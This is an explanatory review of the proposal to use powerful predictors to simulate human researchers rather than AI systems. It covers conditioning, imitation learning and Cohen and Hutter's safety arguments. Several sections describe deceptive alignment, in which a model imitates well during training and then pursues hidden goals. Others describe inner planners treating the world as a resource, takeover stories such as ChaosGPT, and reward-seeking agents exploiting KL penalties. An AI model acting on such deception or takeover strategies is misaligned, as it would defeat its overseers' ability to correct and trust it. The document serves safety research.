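# Predicting humans rather than AIs: a proposed safe use of powerful predictors

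## Prediction, conditioning and the proposal to predict humans

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to estimate what is likely to come next in any passage. Several AI safety researchers have proposed using a very powerful language model to predict what capable people would produce if they worked on a hard problem, while avoiding predictions of what an AI system would produce. The proposal rests on the claim that a prediction is about as safe as whatever it predicts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) states the proposal most fully.

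### How a language model predicts

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict how documents continue, using an enormous amount of text. It receives the beginning of a document, such as a novel, a court ruling or a forum thread, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. Many small adjustments to the model's internal numbers reduce the average penalty. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user supplies. To write a passage, a program draws one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Chatbots go through a further stage,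 post-training, in which examples and rewards turn the base model into an assistant or an agent.

A low penalty does not show how the model works internally. Hubinger and colleagues list possibilities for what the model could be, from a loose collection of rules of thumb to an agent that seeks power while posing as a predictor. Their proposal concerns a strict predictor, which outputs its prediction of what its data source will show next and does not choose outputs for their effects. For instance, it would not give a worse answer now to make later text easier to predict.

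They think large language models may come close to this because what people write depends on the world around them. To continue a match report well, a model needs to represent something about football, the two teams and the newspaper's readers, as well as the reporter. They therefore expect larger models to represent much of the world, in finer detail near the writer and more coarsely further away.

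A predictor has access to that world only through what they call a camera, the process that turns the world into the predictor's data. For a language model, this process has many steps. People do things, and somebody writes some of it down. Part of that writing reaches the internet, a collection program copies some of it, a filter discards some of the copies, and software cuts the rest into tokens. A conversation that nobody recorded never reaches the model. The model often has to estimate even a document's date from the text.

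### Conditioning

Conditioning means giving a predictor an observation, called the conditional, by prompt or by fine-tuning (further training on selected material), and taking its prediction of what goes with that observation. Hubinger and colleagues give an example about their first author, Evan Hubinger. Suppose a predictor with little data about him is given the news that he is leaving the San Francisco Bay Area. It may well predict that he is returning to his family, since people often move for that reason. A predictor with more data would have learned that he grew up in the Bay Area. That makes the family explanation less likely, and an earthquake, which even a very good predictor could not have foreseen, becomes a better one. Because the prediction depends on the rest of the predictor's data, a user who does not know that data well can get a continuation that rests on an unexpected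 explanation.

In the language of probability, the predictor weighs each state of the world *h* that could lie behind an observation *o* by Bayes' rule:

P(*h* | *o*) = P(*o* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*o*)

It then predicts what the camera will show next by taking a weighted average of the predictions each state implies. A state gets more weight if it was more likely beforehand or would have made the observation more likely. The formula describes how a good predictor's outputs would behave, and a real network need not compute the sum explicitly.

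The predictor infers earlier events as well as later ones, since the earthquake would have come before the move. This makes conditioning powerful. A user can supply a record of a researcher starting a project and ask for the report the researcher files a year later. To predict the report, the predictor has to infer the year of work that led to it.

### The diamond in the vault

A conditional that specifies what somebody sees does not guarantee that what they see is real. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the standard illustration, an automated building that guards a diamond. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions by the building's machinery, and outputs the footage that would follow. A search program tries many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some sequences are too complicated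 for anyone to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. In Hubinger and colleagues' version, a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor correctly forecasts that the footage will show a diamond, even though the diamond is gone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor assigns a 90 percent chance to the diamond staying where it is, 9 percent to a theft in plain view and 1 percent to a theft behind a screen. Conditioning on footage that shows a diamond rules out the theft in plain view. The other two possibilities keep their relative odds, which gives about 98.9 percent for the safe diamond and 1.1 percent for the hidden theft. The reassuring footage has therefore made the hidden theft slightly more likely. More footage from the same camera would not help, because the screen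 would make that footage misleading too. Extra cameras might help, but Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on installing sensors faster than a capable system could find ways around them. They looked for a way to get the predictor to report its internal information about the diamond itself.

Hubinger and colleagues assume that nobody has such a method and ask what one can safely do without it. They call the available kind of conditional an observation conditional. For text, the limit applies above all to authorship. A user can condition on an essay that appears under a respected scientist's name, on a trustworthy website, with a date and several endorsements. These are all observations, and somebody or something else could have produced every one of them. The predicted author is the person or system that the predictor infers produced the text, which may not be the author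 the user had in mind. The idea that a model continues text by inferring who might be writing it is now widely used beyond this proposal. For example, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as a stage in which models learn to simulate many different characters.

### The proposal and its core reason

Hubinger and colleagues recommend having the model "predict humans doing complex tasks in the absence of AIs". Their running example is research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, though they expect the method to work for other tasks of equal difficulty. They hope to get somewhat beyond what one person could do, for example by predicting the outcome of a long research programme, but they do not expect conditioning to give safe access to abilities that no human society could have. They also say the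 model should never predict itself or another AI system, because nobody can guarantee that the predicted system is safe. This rules out one of the most common uses of language models, in which the prompt sets up a dialogue and the model writes an AI assistant's lines.

The reason for the prohibition applies even when the predictor is not very intelligent. A person of ordinary ability could do their best to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write. Such an AI system would be far more capable than any human and would deceive people to reach goals that conflict with human interests. Nobody should act on that person's advice, even though the person is neither superintelligent nor malign. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the same holds for a model of modest ability that makes the same attempt, and that hundreds of people doing this could threaten humanity's survival.

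The argument shows that it matters whom or what a model predicts, but not how much damage a poor imitation could do. A weak model that predicts a brilliant manipulator may produce clumsy manipulation, which a careful reader would notice and discard, so the danger should grow with the predictor's skill and with readers' trust in it. Hubinger and colleagues do not try to measure this danger. They adopt the cautious working assumption, without experimental evidence, that reading the predicted output of a malign superintelligence is always fatal, and they look for ways never to do so.

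They also rely on judgement when they call text written only by humans, even unusual humans, "likely to be fairly safe". People lie and manipulate, but readers have long experience of human deception, and its reach has so far been limited by what humans can do. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) see more danger in predicting humans. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, they warn that a model trained to imitate human writing may take on human drives such as self-preservation, which could be dangerous in a system with more than human ability.

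The alternative from Bengio and colleagues, like the 2023 proposal, depends on the difference between predicting an agent and being one. They would convert the training data into statements, most of which record that someone claimed something, and train the predictor to estimate the probability that the claims are true. If this worked, a user could ask about the diamond and not only about the footage. They specify what the conversion must achieve but offer no finished algorithm for it, whereas the proposal to predict humans starts from the kind of model developers already train.

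### Training data, predicted authors and real predictors

The data developers use to train a model and the author users ask it to predict are separate choices, though discussions of the proposal often confuse them. A model trained on millions of AI-written pages can still continue a letter from 1890 as its human writer might have done. A developer could also remove every AI-written page from the data and still get a model that sometimes predicts an AI author, because people write about AI at length. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a predictor can assign some probability to a malign AI having written a text without having seen examples of such an AI's output.

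Hubinger and colleagues see a use for removing AI-written text from the training data. A model that reads a great deal about AI systems but never sees their output might learn that its camera does not pick up such output, and so never predict it. They find three weaknesses in this plan. The model would learn the opposite from even a few AI-written pages that slipped through. Nobody knows how to control what a model learns about its own camera. And a capable AI in the predicted world could persuade people to write what it wanted, and the text would pass as human. Fine-tuning makes data and author harder to tell apart, because it changes the model as any training does. Hubinger and colleagues still count it as conditioning when it narrows a base model's predictions to those that fit some observation.

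Choosing a safe thing to predict does not ensure that training produces a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues (2023) discuss the first problem as outer alignment and the second as inner alignment. A user might specify a trustworthy human author perfectly and still receive dangerous text if the model were an agent that predicted well only because good predictions served some other goal of its own, a condition called deceptive alignment. Hubinger and colleagues thought this relatively unlikely to arise from pretraining, because prediction is a simple objective, and hoped that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings would address the remaining risk.

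Hubinger returned to the question in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a November 2025 document adapted from one he wrote for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. At the start of 2024 he had put the chance that larger-scale pretraining would by itself cause catastrophic misalignment at 5 to 10 percent. He now put it at 1 to 5 percent, because models had grown a great deal and pretraining had continued to produce predictors. These are one researcher's estimates about an argument he helped to make, and they cover only pretraining. Hubinger worries more about reinforcement learning (training by reward) when developers apply it to long real-world tasks such as running a business. Such training favours models that choose outputs for their effects. The description of a language model as a predictor therefore fits a base model best, and it needs separate support for each further stage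 of training.

### Where the idea came from

The proposal grew out of work on human imitation, which means training a model to do what a human would do in the same situation. In the mid-2010s Paul Christiano described a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the site Arbital, he gave a very simple argument for the copycat's safety, that it never does anything its user would not do. He then rejected the copycat because a machine that cannot match a human exactly may copy the wrong things. In a sequel, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he suggested that the human should carry out the task in a way that is easy to imitate. The idea took its present form in 2022, once large language models could predict a continuation of almost any text. Adam Jermyn, replying in *Conditioning Generative Models* to a question from Hubinger, imagined conditioning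 a model on a world that had banned AI research and reading the alignment textbook that that world's human researchers eventually wrote. By July, in *Conditioning generative models with restrictions*, Jermyn judged simulating human researchers more promising than setting traps for deceptive simulated AIs, and thought the main danger was accidentally asking for a future that contains a deceptive AI. In September the research company Conjecture published the essay *Simulators*, which argued that a model trained on text can simulate agents without being one. Hubinger, Jermyn, Johannes Treutlein, Rubi Hudson and Kate Woolverton combined these ideas in January 2023.

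### The questions that the cases test

Eight cases, some of them thought experiments and some of them experiments on trained models, bear on different parts of the proposal:

- A learner trained to copy a human: does copying a person ensure that the copy does nothing the person would not do?
- Asking a predictor for a solution to AI alignment: does a request for unusually good work change the predicted author from a human to an AI?
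- Predicting a world without AI: can any conditional keep AI systems out of the predicted world?
- A predictor that predicts itself or doubts its data: what does a predictor output when its own predictions affect the answer, or when its data may come from a simulation?
- Models trained on the outputs of other models: what does a model take over from text that another model wrote?
- Models trained on different writing about AI: does the way people write about AI alter how a model behaves when it predicts one?
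- AI assistants as predicted characters: is a chatbot still a predictor after post-training, and if so, whom does it predict?
- Using predicted humans for work at and beyond human level: how much useful work can predicted humans supply?

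## A learner trained to copy a human

In what machine learning researchers call imitation learning, a program (the imitator) is trained to copy a person (the demonstrator). For example, the demonstrator might reply to a client's email. Training adjusts the imitator until the probabilities it assigns to possible replies are close to the demonstrator's probabilities of writing them. This is the purest way of predicting humans, because the developers record the demonstrator themselves and know who produced every action in the data. If such a copy were dangerous, the cause would be either the copying or the person.

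### Why a good copy should be safe

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that an advanced imitator would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would then accept extinction. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would differ from any human in these two obvious ways. Training pushes the imitator to be indistinguishable from a human, and an advanced one should come close. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts a catastrophe must explain carefully how the imitation would fail and show that every step is plausible.

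When Grilo (2024) posted a draft of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett replied that he accepted the conclusion but found the argument weak. He argued that nobody has controlled humanity because nobody has been able to, so history is no evidence of what people would do with the ability. Grilo answered that most people stop taking risks for more wealth long before they could dominate anyone, and that many imitators would keep one another in check. Barnett doubted the first point, saying he would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten would take ten trillion dollars without other people's consent, given the chance. He expected imitators to be safe mainly because they would not be powerful enough to take over.

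Barnett's objection does little to weaken the argument for a single exact copy, because such a copy is limited by what the demonstrator cannot do as well as by what the demonstrator would not do. It writes the emails and programs that this person would have written, and no person's emails and programs have ever been enough to conquer the world. But that history covers only individuals working at human speed. It doesn't cover a million copies running a hundred times faster than a person thinks, and speed and numbers are much of what makes imitators attractive. Geoffrey Miller added in the same discussion that some people do want mass death, so the choice of demonstrator matters. Even a well-chosen demonstrator has flaws, and a perfect copy would inherit them.

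### When the copy cannot be exact

Real imitators are imperfect, and Christiano's essay *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, shows why this matters. He imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95 percent of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5 percent. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. Since the person never stacks that slowly, a robot that always stacks the blocks never matches the person, while one that always knocks them over matches 5 percent of the time.

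A standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, gives the same verdict:

KL(robot ‖ human) = Σ robot(*x*) × ln( robot(*x*) / human(*x*) )

The sum runs over everything the robot might do. For the robot that always fails, the divergence is ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0. For a robot with any chance of stacking slowly, it is infinite, because the person has zero probability of doing that. By this measure the best imitator is the robot that always knocks the blocks over, although the teacher would prefer the one that stacks them slowly but successfully. Christiano concludes that developers have no guarantee that an imitator will do only what the person would do, and that they should not even want that guarantee. What they get depends on how the system approximates behaviour it cannot reproduce exactly. As a fallback, he suggests having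 the system maximise something, such as a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour, but he acknowledges that this would bring back some of the problems of maximisation.

Cohen answered the essay in 2019 in the discussion under his forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* He attributed such failures to too little data or a poor approximation, and argued that an imitator will learn every human behaviour it is able to learn. He wrote that wanting the blocks stacked some other way amounts to wishing for a safe general AI. His reply is fair if the imitator can do everything the demonstrator can. An imitator that works in text has no physical disadvantage, since a program can type anything a person can, but it may still be less skilled. For example, a language model that cannot find a proof may still be able to write something that looks like one.

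Language models also learn from a penalty that measures the divergence in the other direction. It averages over what people wrote, so it is large when a model gives a low probability to something people do, but barely rises when a model gives a small probability to something people never do. Reserving one chance in a million for an action no human would take adds about 0.000001 to the penalty at each step, compared with 0.69 for being unsure between two equally likely words. A low average penalty is therefore good evidence about common behaviour but poor evidence about rare behaviour, which matters because a single rare action could be catastrophic.

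### Optimal planners and fictional machines

Cohen and Hutter reply to six objections from other researchers. One, from Christiano, is that a predictor may give weight to the hypothesis that outside intelligences produced its data. This problem applies to predictors in general. The other five objections describe ways an imitator could do something no human would do.

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), the machine learning researcher David Krueger reasoned that human decisions come partly from planning, so a good imitator will learn some approximation of a planning process, but probably not exactly the right one. He worried that if the person plans only a few months ahead, for instance, the imitator might learn a simpler version without that limit, and an unlimited planner with slightly wrong goals could be dangerous. Krueger was uncertain how much this mattered. He allowed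 that the mistakes might be harmless and that developers could restrict the kinds of model they train.

In Cohen and Hutter's version of the objection, "achieve X in the best possible way" is a simpler description than "achieve X as a human would", so a learner biased toward simple descriptions will choose it. The best possible way to achieve X often involves controlling everyone first. They reply that the data rule this description out, because even very thorough people, such as engineers who make ever smaller computer chips, behave nothing like a planner that takes control of the world to guarantee its result. Even if all the actions recorded in a few situations happen to be optimal, a model that acted like a perfect optimiser in those situations and like a human everywhere else would be more complicated than one that acted like a human throughout.

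Cohen had given the core of this reply in 2019, and Krueger called it a very good argument. But Krueger still worried that a neural network might learn to plan in general first, and only later refine this into the limited, error-prone planning that people do. In between, the network would contain a planner without human limits. Cohen and Hutter's reply covers only the end of training, when an advanced learner should have made the correction. The interval before that may do little harm in ordinary pretraining, because the model's outputs go only to the training program. It would matter more for a learner that starts work before it has finished learning.

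Gwern Branwen described a different route to takeover in a 2022 short story, *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the argument, a model that imitates human text starts to interpret its own recent output as the origin story of a superintelligent AI. It continues the story in the usual way, and the AI takes over. Branwen thought this only plausible enough to be worth discussing. Cohen and Hutter see no reason for a model to adopt that interpretation unless someone's prompt begins such a story. ChaosGPT was prompted this way in a 2023 experiment, when a user told a language-model agent to destroy humanity. Even then, the model is predicting a human author, and no human author knows how to take over the world. Its story might say that a machine seized the power grid, but it would not contain working instructions for doing so.

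This reply depends on the predicted author being human. If the model inferred that a real AI had written the text so far, its predictions would no longer be limited by what a novelist knows. That inference would be strange for an imitator trained only on records of known people, but less so for a model trained on internet text. The reply also addresses only extinction. An agent that plays a villain and has access to real tools could still do plenty of harm that a human author knows how to describe.

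### Parts of the model with goals of their own

Two objections come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone. Cohen and Hutter take the earlier one from *Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008). To predict a person well, a model may have to decide what to pay attention to and what to work out next. Those decisions serve the goal of accurate prediction, and most goals are easier to reach after taking control of humanity and all its resources. The objection is that the part of the model that directs attention will find this strategy and act on it.

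Cohen and Hutter first point out that the step about "most goals" is most plausible for long-term goals, and that this part of the model only needs one good prediction, very soon. Their main reply is that the part would have no reason to look for a way out. Any system that pursues a goal needs some model of what its actions lead to. A simple model would cover only the computation itself, in which certain choices lead to better predictions, and would stop when the computation ends. A more complicated one would add that the computation runs on a machine on Earth and that some choices could affect the world outside it. Engineers build computers so that running a program has no such side effects, so none of the part's earlier choices would have had any visible effect outside before the computation finished. Both models would therefore explain all its experience equally well, and a learner that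 favors simple explanations would settle on the simple one, which includes no outside world to affect.

Cohen and Hutter argue that the complicated model needs extra complexity even if a system able to predict humans already has a detailed picture of Earth, including the computers on it. That picture contains only what actually happens. To choose between actions, the part would need to predict what would follow from each one, so it would have to find the right computer in the picture and connect its own options to it.

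It is hard to say how much complexity this adds, especially for a model that has read thousands of descriptions of systems like itself. Hubinger and colleagues discuss nearly the same danger as a problem of resource management. A model that learns to use its own computation well might come to treat the rest of the world as one more resource for making predictions. They doubt that behavioural tests could distinguish such a model from a safe one. They hope that the boundary between the model and the world is a natural one to learn, or that researchers can check it by inspecting the model's internals. Like Cohen and Hutter, they rely on the safe version being easier to learn, but they are less sure that it is.

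Yudkowsky raised a later objection on Twitter in January 2023, writing that a system that can simulate a human doing mathematics or planning must somewhere contain the ability to do mathematics or planning. Cohen and Hutter add the step that would make this dangerous, in which the planning ability finds that controlling humans is the best way to reach its ends and then controls them. They reply that an imitator needs the human kind of planning, which is fairly good but a bit lazy. They also point out that planning differs from carrying out a plan. A planning routine takes a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do, and returns a plan. Given the goal of manufacturing computers by sending emails and using a bank account, it would return a list of emails and payments, but no computers would be made until something sent the emails and made the payments. An imitator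 uses the plan only to help work out what the person would type.

This exposes a gap in the argument, because a model can contain a planner that doesn't control its output. Hubinger and colleagues describe one way the planner could gain control. People plan far ahead, so a model that predicts them well will contain machinery for long-term planning, and further training could connect this machinery directly to the model's own choices. They think this is especially likely under reinforcement learning. Imitation alone does not reward the model for making the connection.

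### Deceptive alignment

The most debated objection is deceptive alignment, which Hubinger and four co-authors described in 2019 in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. For an imitator, the argument supposes that training produces a model containing an agent with a long-term goal. The agent understands that it is part of a computer program, that poor imitation during training would change its parameters (the numbers that determine what the model computes), and that its outputs will later affect the world. It therefore imitates well until training ends and then pursues its own goal. Nobody could tell this model from an honest imitator by its behaviour in training. Hubinger and his co-authors said only that this might happen, and Cohen and Hutter note that the examples in the 2019 paper came from reinforcement learning.

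Cohen and Hutter doubt that the agent would acquire the beliefs it needs. As with the part that directs attention, its task doesn't require it to think of itself as living in a world that continues after the current computation. The agent could predict human behaviour well without any idea of what it is itself.

Cohen and Hutter also doubt that the agent could survive training. The model must contain a component that works out what a human would do. During training, the agent's only useful contribution is to approve that component's answer every time, and they remark that "a rock could do that". Training adjusts all the model's parameters to improve prediction, including those that make up the agent. Those parameters would improve prediction more if they did something else, such as spotting exceptions, so training should gradually repurpose them. The agent cannot prevent this because it has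 only one safe choice at each step, so it cannot steer the adjustments.

Cohen and Hutter say this argument is not conclusive. It is harder to make when the agent and the imitating component share parameters, and they trust it less than arguments that apply to every kind of model. They still expect the agent to fade in that case, much as a network that had learned to identify both pictures and music would lose its ability to identify music if later training used only pictures. A commenter under *Just Imitate Humans?* had suggested the opposite outcome. If the agent imitates well because it knows what training rewards, its goal makes no difference to its output, so training would improve its knowledge without changing its goal. Neither prediction about this hypothetical network is supported by an experiment.

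Hubinger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about predictors in 2023 by comparing the complexity of goals. They assumed that training tends to find simple models. An honest predictor and a deceptive model both need a good picture of the world, so the comparison depends on how complex their goals are to specify. Most goals developers might want a model to have, such as satisfying human preferences, are complicated to specify even for a system with complete information about the world. A deceptive model can instead have a very simple goal of its own and work out during training what its developers want. Prediction is unusual because it is itself a very simple goal, so a deceptive model would be little or no simpler than an honest one. This simplicity also helps if a model picks up rough substitutes for the intended goal early in training and would turn deceptive once it understands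 the real one, because a very simple goal leaves little time for the substitutes to take hold.

Hubinger and colleagues add that an instruction to predict the data is incomplete without a specification of the camera. The model needs a rule for cases its training never settled, such as what to predict when several sources could have produced a text, or when nobody is left to collect any. The simplest rule may be to consider every possible source, including simulated ones, which has its own dangers. Restricting the rule to physical sources takes extra specification. A deceiver could skip this, because it can adopt whichever rule brings it the most power. But it needs a different kind of camera for its goal. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, it needs a way to tell how many there are in any state of the world. Whether the honest predictor has the advantage therefore depends on which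 of the two specifications is simpler, and nobody has measured either. Hubinger and colleagues recommend collecting data in as simple a way as possible to favor the honest predictor.

Hubinger and colleagues assume that knowledge of the world is equally available to both kinds of model, while Cohen and Hutter think that a deceiver needs extra complexity to connect its own outputs with that knowledge. If Cohen and Hutter are right, deception is even less likely than the 2023 comparison suggests. Hubinger and colleagues, however, expect models to learn about their own situation eventually, because it helps with prediction. For example, it could help a model guess how its developers filtered the data or predict text by similar AI systems. Jacob Pfau, commenting on their argument, expected this benefit to grow as developers filter their data more strictly. An imitator that learns from a few recorded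 people would have less use for such knowledge than a model that learns from the internet.

A deceptive model has an advantage when users ask what researchers would have written in a world that never existed. Nobody can compare its answer with the truth, so it could say almost anything. If the model is instead trained to copy a recorded demonstrator, somebody can at least ask that person.

### Copying people before someone builds something worse

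Cohen's 2019 post began by imagining a group of happy volunteers in a house with a computer, earnestly trying to follow instructions. Developers would show them documents and videos and record what they typed. A learner would copy the household's behaviour, and the developers would then run many copies of the learner at speeds much faster than human thought. Cohen wondered whether enough copies could police the world's computers and prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI.

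Cohen's most persistent critic in the thread thought that the copies would arrive too late. The critic argued that an imitation must be very accurate to be safe, while many dangerous abilities require only a rough model of people, and pointed out that reinforcement learning had reached human level in multiplayer video games before imitation had. An imitator also has to learn human quirks that are irrelevant to the task. Cohen replied that a system able to take over the world would have to model people's strategic thinking in detail, so it would need the same knowledge as an imitator and would still have to learn how to use it. They did not agree, and the critic still doubted that a few dozen people could work out a safe plan for using the copies.

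Neither of them described what developers went on to do. Developers first trained systems to predict humans, as Cohen hoped, but then used those systems as the starting point for training by reward, which he wanted to avoid.

Cohen also argued in the thread that moderate errors about human values would do limited harm. An imitator that misjudged how much its demonstrator valued punctuality would still act like a recognisable person. It would become indifferent to human life only through an extreme mistake, which the data should easily correct. His argument is persuasive for situations like those in the data. In unfamiliar situations, the data may not correct such mistakes, so Cohen's design had the learner ask the real people whenever it expected to learn enough from their answer.

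### A learner that asks when it is unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, developed this idea into an algorithm with a mathematical guarantee. Earlier theory had assumed that the learner's surroundings restart, as if a driver received a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues wanted a guarantee that holds without restarts. Their learner has no separate training period but learns while it works, and at each step either it or the human chooses the action.

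The learner starts with a list of possible models of the human, each with an initial weight for how likely it is. Whenever the human acts, the learner updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then ranks the models by weight and keeps the plausible ones. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least a small fraction, α, of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.

An ordinary Bayesian predictor would average the models' predictions. This learner takes, for each action, the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it, and uses whatever probability is left over to ask the human. Suppose that three models are plausible and only two actions are possible:

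| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Model 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Learner acts alone (lowest value) | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The learner takes A with probability 0.6, takes B with probability 0.1, and asks the human to choose with probability 0.3. If Model 1 is correct, the human would take A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, so the learner on its own takes neither action more often than the human would. When the human's choices are included, A happens with probability 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.81, and B with probability 0.19. No action can become more than 1.3 times as likely as it was with the human alone. As the models come to agree, the learner asks less often and this limit falls towards 1. An action that the human would never take has probability zero in the correct model, so the learner never takes it, whatever the other models predict.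 A predictor that averaged the three models could still take it.

All this depends on the correct model staying among the plausible ones. Cohen and colleagues prove that it always does so with a probability of at least

1 − α / *w*

where *w* is the correct model's starting weight. They also limit how much the learner asks. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and *N* is the number of possible actions, then the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

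*N* × (24/*w* + 12) / α³

Because this sum is finite, the learner must ask less and less often, though it may never stop entirely. A smaller α makes the learner safer but allows it to ask far more. The main theorem combines the two formulas to show that an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the human in charge the whole time remains unlikely with the learner in charge. The upper bound on the event's probability falls to zero as its probability under the human does. The theorem covers any event, so the developers do not have to list the dangers in advance.

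Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with a probability of one third, two thirds or one. A client leaves for good when the recommendations clearly stop fitting those wishes, and a single wrong choice is enough if the client always wants that feature. The learner considered about half a million models of the agent, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Each of the 20 runs lasted 32,768 steps, of which roughly 12,300 would have brought a client's request. The learner asked for help 487 times per run on average, and no client left in any run.

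The proven guarantee is far weaker than this performance. If all the models start with equal weight, the formula for this example allows the sum of θ³ to reach about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768. The main theorem limits an event's probability to less than 1 here only if the human's own chance of causing the event is smaller than one in 10 to the power of 10¹⁹. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α and *w* disappointing and do not know whether it can be improved. The proof shows that safe imitation without restarts is possible in principle, but the evidence that it can also be efficient comes from a small simulation in which the correct model was on the list.

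That last condition is the hardest to meet. Cohen and colleagues admit that any computer model of a real person will be wrong somewhere, and they leave open what happens when the list contains only good approximations. Choosing a sensible value for α also requires guessing the correct model's starting weight. The main theorem assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it, which fails if clients object to dealing with a machine. Tracking every plausible model of a person would also take an impossible amount of computation. Cohen and colleagues cite other researchers' experiments with a method that needs less computation, in which several imitators learn side by side and defer to the demonstrator when they disagree. This method made imitators more robust, though only in settings that restart.

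A language model normally has a single set of parameters and no demonstrator to ask for help. It gives one prediction, which is closer to the average over models than to the minimum. When developers train such a model further by reward, they commonly penalise it for moving away from the original predictor, measured by KL divergence. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show that this penalty does not reliably control a capable agent when the original is only a Bayesian prediction of someone trustworthy. Such a predictor gives some probability to actions that the trusted person would never take, and a reward-seeking agent can take those actions with little penalty. Their theoretical alternative is to keep the agent close to the cautious learner, which gives an action probability only if every plausible model of the person does.

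## Asking a predictor for a solution to AI alignment

An imitator trained on recordings of people copies someone its developers chose, but nobody can record a person solving the AI alignment problem because nobody has solved it. A user who wants a solution from a predictor has to describe a document that would contain one, and the predictor infers who would have written it. Hubinger and colleagues use this request as their central example. It shows a conflict within the proposal, because the better the work a user asks for, the less likely it is that a human wrote it.

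### The title as a prompt

The simplest such prompt is a title. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model wrote that there was unfortunately no single solution. This was a reasonable prediction because most documents with that title would only discuss what a solution might involve. They then added "ARC Technical Report" before the title, where ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a research group in the field. This time the model wrote that the report presented a full solution, and it described what the sections would cover.

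The new words shifted the prediction towards writers who would at least attempt the task. But the conditional specified only a document that claims to solve alignment, so Hubinger and colleagues could not tell whether the output was the model's best attempt. GPT-3.5 had also been post-trained, so it is a doubtful example of a pure predictor.

A prompt like this can also fail harmlessly. "The Definitive Alignment Textbook", complete with endorsements, would make a good April Fools' joke, and a predictor might continue it as one. The user can make this less likely by adding observations, such as technical reviews of the book and cryptographically signed statements from researchers who have checked it, but each addition also makes the whole set of observations harder for real researchers to bring about.

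The report's date raises a similar difficulty. A solution published this year would require a sudden breakthrough. A user could ask for a report from 2050, which would allow more time to find a solution but also more time for someone to build a dangerous AI. Hubinger and colleagues suspected that the models of 2022 did not predict the future at all and treated text with a future date as fiction. One version of GPT-3.5 often classified newspaper articles as inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, but its classifications were not reliable, since it also accepted a story dated July about snow in New York.

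### Why better work points to an AI

Hubinger and colleagues use chess to explain the shift from human to AI authors. Suppose a predictor's input shows that somebody has published an exceptionally strong game. In 1990, the best explanation would have been that two exceptional human players had met. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game, even one with the same moves, almost certainly came from a computer program, because programs could play at that level and hardly any people could.

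Mathematics went through a similar change in the autumn of 2026. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. A predictor trained on text up to 2020 would have attributed a correct solution to a mathematician, but one trained on this year's news would attribute it to AI agents, or to people working with them. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of a stronger result, which Terence Tao described that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. A predictor can't correctly attribute such work to humans alone or to AIs alone.

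Computers can check these proofs, so readers can rely on the theorems without trusting whoever found them. Hubinger and colleagues considered accepting only machine-checkable proofs from a predictor, whoever the predicted author was. They doubted this would help much, because people cannot formally verify most of the outputs they want, and a valid proof could still contain something that harms its reader. A solution to alignment would also need claims about how trained systems behave in the world, which a proof checker cannot verify.

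The 2023 paper also contains an early sign of a model attributing text to an AI. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the heading "The future of AI", and it wrote a bland essay about jobs and misuse that ended with "This article was written by an AI writer." They inferred that by the end of the essay the model gave most of its probability to an AI author. But they noted that post-training might have taught the model to call itself an AI, and that when they asked for the author directly below the title, it answered "Sophia". The answers might have differed because the essay's wording changed the prediction, or because a byline at the end of an article is more common in AI writing. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that some post-trained models can identify their own output while base models cannot, which is another reason not to treat this sample as evidence of how base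 models behave.

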